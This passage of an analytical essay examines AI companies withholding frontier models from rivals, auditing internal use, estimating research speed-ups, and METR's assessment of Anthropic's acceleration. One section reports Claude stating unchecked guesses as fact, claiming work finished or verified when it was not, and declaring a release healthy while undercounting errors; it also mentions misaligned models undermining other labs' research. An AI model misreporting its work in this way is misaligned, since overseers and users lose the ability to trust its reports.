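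It is unclear how isolated Amodei is. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", but leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits on frontier AI that week. Their support does not refute Sacks, since all these companies might gain from rules that keep new competitors out.

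### Checking what happens inside

A limit on internal use is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot see whether a company is following it. A customer notices when a model refuses a request, but nobody outside the company would notice if its agents began working on the next model ten days too soon.

annawang proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The company could not use that version for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days later, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. It could continue training the model in the meantime. A ban on that would encourage the company to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

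The hash proves exactly which model a company declared and when, but not that nobody used it. To check that, an auditor would need records of which models the company's agents were running. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help here, because they sit among the researchers and can ask why a supposedly idle model is occupying thousands of chips.

Even then, some cheating would continue. Staff who are allowed to use the new model for safety research could learn things that also make the next model more capable, because the same experiment often serves both purposes. A company could also fail to declare a model. But many engineers would have to keep that secret, and the penalty could be much larger than the benefit of starting a few weeks early. Auditing looks good enough for a wait that companies mostly accept, but less adequate for a long pause that one of them badly wants to break.

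### Countries outside the agreement

An American law would not slow Chinese labs. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait delayed the most advanced systems by about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it could use up two-thirds of a six-month lead or a third of a twelve-month lead.

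Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, above all export controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The argument holds for a modest delay, but not for the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants, which would need an agreement with China.

China would want something in return for signing an AI agreement, and it has little reason to sign one that only preserves an American lead. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty, by comparison, places obligations on the countries that already have the weapons. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline would not restrict what either country does. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and refusing Chinese laboratories access to American models would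 not show that.

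## How much the best model speeds up a rival's research

Denying rivals the best model can give more time for safety work, or entrench the leader, only to the extent that it slows the rivals' research. The slowdown depends on how much more the withheld model would speed up their research than the best substitute would. This difference is usually much smaller than the model's speedup compared with using no AI.

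### The cost of falling back

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of research by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so research overall goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose AI can help with 60% of a laboratory's work. If the best model makes that part five times as fast, the laboratory as a whole works 1/(0.4 + 0.12), or 1.92, times as fast as it would without AI. If the next-best model makes that part three times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.2), or 1.67. Switching from the best model to the next-best would therefore slow the laboratory by about 13%, while losing all AI would slow it by 48%.

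The result depends heavily on f. With the same invented values of s:

| Share of research AI can speed up (f) | Speed with the best model | Speed with the next-best model | Loss from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.25 | 5% |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.67 | 13% |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.14 | 23% |
| 95% | 4.17 | 2.73 | 35% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 3.00 | 40% |

When f is small, people and slow experiments limit the laboratory's speed whichever model it uses. As f approaches 1, its speed depends almost entirely on the model, and the loss approaches the full 40%. Denying a rival the better model therefore slows it more as AI takes over more of the research, even if the gap between the models stays the same.

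A better model may also do work that the weaker one cannot. If the best model speeds up 70% of the research fivefold and the next-best speeds up 60% of it threefold, the loss is 27%, twice as much as before. Nat McAleese describes going from a model that could barely code to one that did nearly all of his coding, which suggests that such jumps happen.

A topic filter has a smaller effect than a complete refusal. If f is 60% and the filter covers a third of the work that AI can speed up, the loss falls from 13% to about 5%, because the laboratory can still use the best model for the rest. A shortage of chips also reduces the loss, because a laboratory that spends much of its time waiting for experiments has a lower f. Trailing companies have worse substitutes than the leaders, but their shortage of chips partly offsets this disadvantage.

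### What agents can do for researchers

Nobody has measured f or s directly for a frontier company, though several kinds of evidence bear on them.

OpenAI estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the share for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

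These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much an older model slows its user down. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The task then takes just under two hours on average with October's agents and over two and a half with March's, so a team stuck with the March agents would be about 26% slower at such tasks. That difference reflects seven months of progress in models and tools, on work chosen to suit them. A rival that lost access to one company's model would usually have a substitute less out of date than that.

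The speedup also depends on how much AI each researcher uses. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. A developer pays only the running costs of its own model, while a competitor pays the list price or a negotiated discount. So even with unrestricted access, a smaller laboratory would probably get less out of the best model than its developer does.

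METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures how long a task can take a skilled human before a model fails at it half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a model three months behind would manage about 15 hours. The difference matters a lot to someone handing over a two-day project, but less for an afternoon's debugging, which both models can usually do.

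Agents are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the best model can't choose a good research direction, a rival without it loses nothing in that part of the work. OpenAI also cautioned in September that its overall progress was probably lagging behind its use of agents because of bottlenecks.

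In a follow-up experiment that METR published in February 2026, experienced open-source developers took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The developers behind the 18% estimate came from METR's randomized trial in early 2025, in which the 16 participants took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools were far weaker then, so the earlier result is now mainly of historical interest.

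The trial is still a reason to distrust researchers' estimates of their own speed. A commenter in wunan's *Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites it when doubting a system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. Another LessWrong post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, disputes a later fourfold productivity figure and gives a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up research labor by a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

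But even if the fourfold figure were right, progress might not double. If AI makes people four times as fast at 60% of the work, the formula gives an overall speed of 1.82 times the original. Companies and their critics often disagree about uplift because one side means how fast people finish particular tasks and the other means how fast models improve.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

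Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for automated research. According to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. Anthropic tested for this acceleration by looking for the sustained, AI-driven doubling that it did not find in June.

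In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate such work fully. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the rating, but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

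METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Its most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that the argument was harder to check because Anthropic had kept so much evidence private.

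By June, Anthropic was considering acceleration separately. It gave most weight to its own staff's experience that the new model could not substitute for them. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Claude presented an unchecked guess as fact in 41, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. While monitoring one production release, Claude checked for only one type of error and declared the release healthy, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 when asked to investigate. Failures like these lower s because a person has to check work that looks finished.

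To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. The new model scored 161.3, against 158.9 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at the old rate. Two models whose margins of error overlap are weak evidence for that conclusion. METR's own tests, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, also fitted the existing trend, but METR could not use them to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

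In August, Anthropic wrote in its next Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, followed by the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

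### METR's inside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on how fast a frontier AI company is progressing. A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

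When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR could not tell whether this was because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative judgment that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

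Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. In September, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5.

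The public has to take part of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions, which Anthropic made to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It is reasonable for a company to protect such information, but outsiders have less evidence for judging how much a rival would gain from the best model.

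METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and read the evidence as showing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

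### What the leader's speed-up means for a rival

None of these figures is a marginal uplift. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace in 2026 with its pace in earlier years, when its researchers were already using some AI.

With these figures, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much denial slows a rival. In the example with f at 60%, the best model gives a speed of 1.92, which happens to match Anthropic's central estimate of just below 2. If the next-best model is three-fifths as fast at the work AI can do, denial slows a rival by about 13%. After a year, the rival would be about 1.6 months behind where it would have been with the better model.

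If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's wider range, AI alone sped Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.24 to 2.6. With the same assumptions about the two models, denial would slow a rival by 4% to 21%, or set it back two weeks to two and a half months a year. The assumed speeds of 5 and 3 are invented, and a company whose own model is nearly as good would lose very little, so these figures are not forecasts.

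The Fable 5 system card compares the withheld model with its fallback, Opus 4.8, more directly. Anthropic tested how much each model could speed up the training of a small language model, averaging about 30 attempts. The withheld model, with its safeguards off, made training 69.6 times as fast, while Opus 4.8 made it 32.6 times as fast.

But much of the gap arose because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further optimization and accepted the result as good enough. The older Opus 4.7 reached 50.7 times, and Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A rival could probably close much of the gap by telling Opus 4.8 to keep trying, or by running it many times and keeping the best result.

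The test also measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast researchers work. On another of Anthropic's tasks, speeding up a kernel (a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip), the new model achieved a speed-up of 431 times and Opus 4.7 achieved 372. Anthropic considers anything above 300 equivalent to 40 hours of human effort. A laboratory that mainly wants to save that week of work could use either model.

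Some of the leader's advantage comes from internal models that no customer can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz points out that if you look only at public models, you can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration is clearer when internal models are included. If Anthropic removed the filter from Fable 5, a rival still wouldn't have Model 2, so Anthropic's own speed is a poor guide to how much the rival would gain.

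### Restricting others while below the threshold

In June, Anthropic decided to filter Fable 5 but rated the model below the threshold for automated research. Several explanations could reconcile these decisions, some more convincing than others.

The simplest explanation is that the filter and the threshold concern different dangers, since a careless developer could do harm with even a modest speed-up. That is consistent, but by Anthropic's own findings, the filter could then have done only limited good. If AI made Anthropic's research well under twice as fast, a rival that lost all AI would lose less than half its speed, and a rival that went from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would lose far less. If those models made research 1.5 and 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, the filter would slow the rival by 7%.

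A better defense is that Anthropic was preparing for what came next, since its measurements lag behind events and a classifier takes months to refine. Within two months of the release, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and by November METR thought the pace had doubled. In hindsight, the filter that had seemed premature in June was only a few months early. But this defense fits poorly with Anthropic's argument, in the same system card, that the new model's scores were inconsistent with compounding acceleration. Anthropic could still have been guarding against being wrong, but that would have been equally a reason for caution about its own use of the model.

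Anthropic had another safety reason for the filter, which would apply even if Fable 5 did not speed up rivals' research. It counted the filter as a partial safeguard against a misaligned Claude undermining research at other large AI companies, because they would have less reason to use Fable 5 for that research. However, a company whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 is still relying on Claude, and Anthropic rated the two models as about equally well aligned.

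The decisions are hardest to reconcile on the standard of evidence. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling attributable to AI before treating its own use of the model as dangerous acceleration, but it restricted everyone else while admitting it was uncertain how severe the risks were. METR had criticized the company in February for overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and in June Anthropic cited that kind of acceleration as a reason to restrict its customers.

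Anthropic could answer that the two standards reflect different burdens. Giving up the use of its best model for research would be a major sacrifice, while it expected the filter to affect only a tiny share of traffic, and a less burdensome precaution needs less evidence to justify it. But Anthropic would bear the burden of restricting itself, while other laboratories bear most of the burden of the filter, so it is easy for the company to consider that burden small.

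The threshold also leaves out part of the danger Anthropic describes. In the February report, Anthropic warned that automated research under human control could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". That danger depends on how much faster one group moves than the others, but the threshold measures only the speed of Anthropic's own research. The filter could widen the gap without bringing the company closer to its threshold.

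Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier laboratories to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model has crossed it if the model is still below it but obviously risky. Anthropic took that second kind of precaution with its customers' research in June, months before the 14-day wait for its own research.

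## Whether a short lead grows into a lasting one

Denial might leave a rival a month or two further behind each year. If the lead never grows beyond that, the leader gains little time for safety work and little power over anyone. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Whether that is true depends on how much better AI speeds up further AI research.

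### The feedback loop

Better software lets a company get more work out of the same chips. Once AI systems do the research, some of that extra work goes into improving the software again. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the outcome in many models depends on how steeply the returns diminish. This is captured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles.

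Suppose AI systems do all the research, the company gets no more chips, and software efficiency has just doubled in four months. The AI systems now do research twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so it takes 2.8 months. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research and takes eight months. If r is exactly 1, the extra speed offsets the extra difficulty, and the next doubling takes as long as the last.

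| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinite efficiency within a finite time, about 14 months if r is 2 and three years if r is 1.2. Real software would approach some limit first, and progress would slow. The software intelligence explosion is the period before that slowdown. It could start gradually. If r is 1.2, the pace of progress takes about a year and a half to double, compared with seven months if r is 2.

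### From months to multiples

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them three months behind. The leader is ahead by however many doublings fit into three months. With a steady doubling time, its software is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as efficient:

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
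| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A follower can therefore stay exactly three months behind and still see the gap in capability widen, even if nobody denies it anything. If r is below 1, the gap narrows instead. Once capability takes 64 months to double, a three-month lead amounts to a gap of about 3%.

A leader that is eight times ahead gets eight times as much AI work from each chip, so a rival with eight times as many chips could do as much work. The leader's AI isn't necessarily eight times as clever. The eightfold gap opens only after the one-month pace has lasted for three months. In the example with r at 2, the leader is only about 3.5 times ahead when its first one-month doubling begins.

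Denial adds months to the lead, and each added month widens the gap in efficiency more when progress is faster. In the earlier example, a rival without the best model fell about 1.6 months further behind in a year. That delay widens the gap by a factor of 1.3 if efficiency doubles every four months, and by a factor of 3 if it doubles every month. The delay would probably also be longer, since losing the best model slows a rival more once AI does most of the research.

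But a gap can grow and then close. When the leader's software gets near its limit, the leader slows down, and the follower reaches the same point a few months later. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to use those months to gain something the follower could not get just by catching up, such as control of the chip supply or political power.

### Forecasts of an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without any more chips. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often requires a lot of computing power, but they found possible ways around both obstacles. For example, better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past,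 so a company might be able to keep shortening them.

In another 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the speed and size of such an explosion, assuming that AI had fully automated AI research. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A three-month lead would be worth at least nine months of progress at recent rates in the first case, and at least two and a half years in the second.

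Their range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, so they were far from certain that progress would accelerate. Because 1.2 is close to 1, the threshold for acceleration, a measurement error could change whether the middle value predicts acceleration.

Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This can overestimate r because some methods work much better at large scale. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each fragment of text. He supposes, with made-up numbers, that it multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers such a method and then scales up its training, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra chips. In a software explosion, the number of chips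 would hardly increase, so companies would not get that part of the gain.

Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers and yearly measurements, the correction reduces the efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. That cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Even a modest correction could therefore change a forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

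### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The most common objection to these forecasts is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company has ten times as much AI labor but the same number of chips, the new AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. But they could also choose and design experiments more carefully, and run smaller ones.

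Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labor and computing power start out equally important, and a company adds AI labor without adding chips:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

σ measures how easily labor can substitute for computing power. If σ is 0.5, adding labor can at most double the research effort. If σ is above 1, the effort keeps growing as labor is added.

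Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so they examined how much the companies had shifted from researchers to chips. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which means labor and computing power can easily replace each other.

Their other version counts how many experiments near the scale of the current best models a company can afford. Models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would be useless without more experiments.

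A software explosion is plausible under the first estimate. Under the second, it could happen only if improving algorithms made further improvements so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

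Two papers add detail to the theory but do not resolve the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates four possible bottlenecks: human labor for the tasks that AI cannot do, chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, and chips for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labor and sets aside shortages of computing for training and experiments. It distinguishes AI that becomes cheaper to run from AI that can take over tasks only people could do before. If research needs all of its tasks done, extra copies of an AI help less and less as long as people still have to do some of the tasks. A leader whose AI is the first to take over those remaining tasks could therefore gain more than its benchmark scores suggest.

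The strongest new evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the most extreme bottleneck views, because labor had increased much faster than before while the growth of computing power had not sped up. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of chips will limit progress a bit later. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, and writes that it "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

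Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds the same result more alarming. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. Doubling the overall pace without extra chips would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the labor input must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the increase needed by now is around 10 times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12 times, but such self-reports have a poor record.

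Keeping up the faster pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing. If it does and the gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a company's pace could also nearly double as it approaches the ceiling in the first row of the table, and then stop accelerating. At this stage, it is hard to tell from a doubling which of the two is happening.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If AI also had to improve chip technology and build more chips, the gains would spread across many industries and countries. A chip shortage would therefore limit the leader's advantage partly by making the leader depend on other companies.

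### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that at first sight looked like the start of an explosion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training, so lower is better.

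Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw offers a less dramatic explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break in the trend coincides with a model that combined two years of research. OpenAI could then have made several quick improvements with unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation would have to be shown to be better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, measured by perplexity, GPT-5.2 was hardly better pretrained than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older,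 which fits this account. A company that fixes a neglected part of its work can improve very quickly for a while without any feedback loop.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

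The reverse happened in 2026, when loss improved abruptly but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So the sevenfold figure, which describes one stage of training at one company, is a poor guide to how fast anyone's lead is growing.

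The recent history of which company led is more useful. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's rate doubled too, but not until late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either jump, it caught up and took the lead.

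nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had reached OpenAI a year earlier, and not from AI doing the research. METR's authors saw internal evidence that he did not, so their judgment that AI is mainly responsible deserves more weight. But whatever caused the two jumps, the first one did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. The example is reassuring only up to a point, because AI did little of the research in 2024. OpenAI's better models could not yet do much to help it stay ahead.

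### How far apart developers are now

Outsiders cannot compare the companies' best internal models, but several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

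These numbers rise between releases even if nothing else changes. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind in the next 29 days. Comparing models on the day of their release is fairer:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

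These estimates don't show a steadily growing lead. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate, but the difference is too small to conclude much from. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026.

Followers look further behind on other tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of these estimates is specifically about frontier AI research, the ability that would keep a lead growing.

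A lead can stay the same in months while growing in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would have caught up in about 11 months. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time for the best public models at 3.6 months. At that pace, a model with a 4.4-month lead could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long.

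Raschka's comparison also excludes private models. If a leader keeps its best model internal for three months, its real lead over the best open model could be six months while the public gap stays at three. Anthropic introduced its filter only in June, so the data provide very little evidence about how denial affects the gap over several years.

### What closes a gap, and what denial changes

Followers stay close partly because they can reuse the leader's work. A published method saves them months of failed attempts, and sometimes just knowing that an approach works is enough. A leader can hinder this reuse by keeping its methods secret, but not by refusing access to its model. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping competitors, while Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data though he acknowledged it would show competitors where the company stood. Secrecy and denial of access reinforce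 each other, because a rival that has to rediscover an unpublished method must do so with a weaker model.

Ideas also spread when engineers move to a competitor, because they know which experiments failed and which small details made a training run work. Denial doesn't directly affect this either. But if AI agents do most of the research, fewer people will understand the details, and more of the knowledge will be in code, records and models that stay with the company. A leader that automates its research could therefore stop ideas from spreading this way, even if it sold its model to everyone.

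Of the ways a follower can catch up, denial affects distillation most directly. Distillation lets a follower catch up with what the leader has released without repeating the research behind it, but it is much less useful for overtaking the leader. If distillation is the main reason open models stay only three months behind, a successful ban on it could widen the gap more than the filter on frontier AI research does.

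Cheaper computing lets a follower reproduce last year's best model for much less than the leader paid. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of computing power falls dramatically relative to wages, and better algorithms reduce the amount a company needs. Denial does not change the price of chips, but a follower without the best model may take longer to find more efficient algorithms. The leader also pays the lower prices when it trains its next model, which limits how much cheaper computing helps a follower catch up.

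Other forces help the leader. Lambert has written in Interconnects that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The leader can spend the revenue from those tasks on chips and researchers. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert adds that closed laboratories might gain a further advantage by training directly on user feedback.

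Denial can weaken both of these advantages for the company that practices it. With a narrow filter on AI research, Anthropic loses few customers and little feedback. But a company that keeps its best model internal gives up the revenue and feedback from that model, and has to hope that faster research makes up for the loss.

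## Whether access can be withheld, and what outside safety research loses

A developer has to keep its best model internal to be sure that no outsider is using it. Once it sells the model, it has to refuse particular customers or topics, and how well this works depends heavily on whom it is trying to stop.

### Rivals who can buy elsewhere

OpenAI and Google lose little when Anthropic refuses them access, because their own models are nearly as good. A refusal can also push a weaker rival to build a substitute, as Tony Wu expected at xAI, and the next refusal then hurts that rival less.

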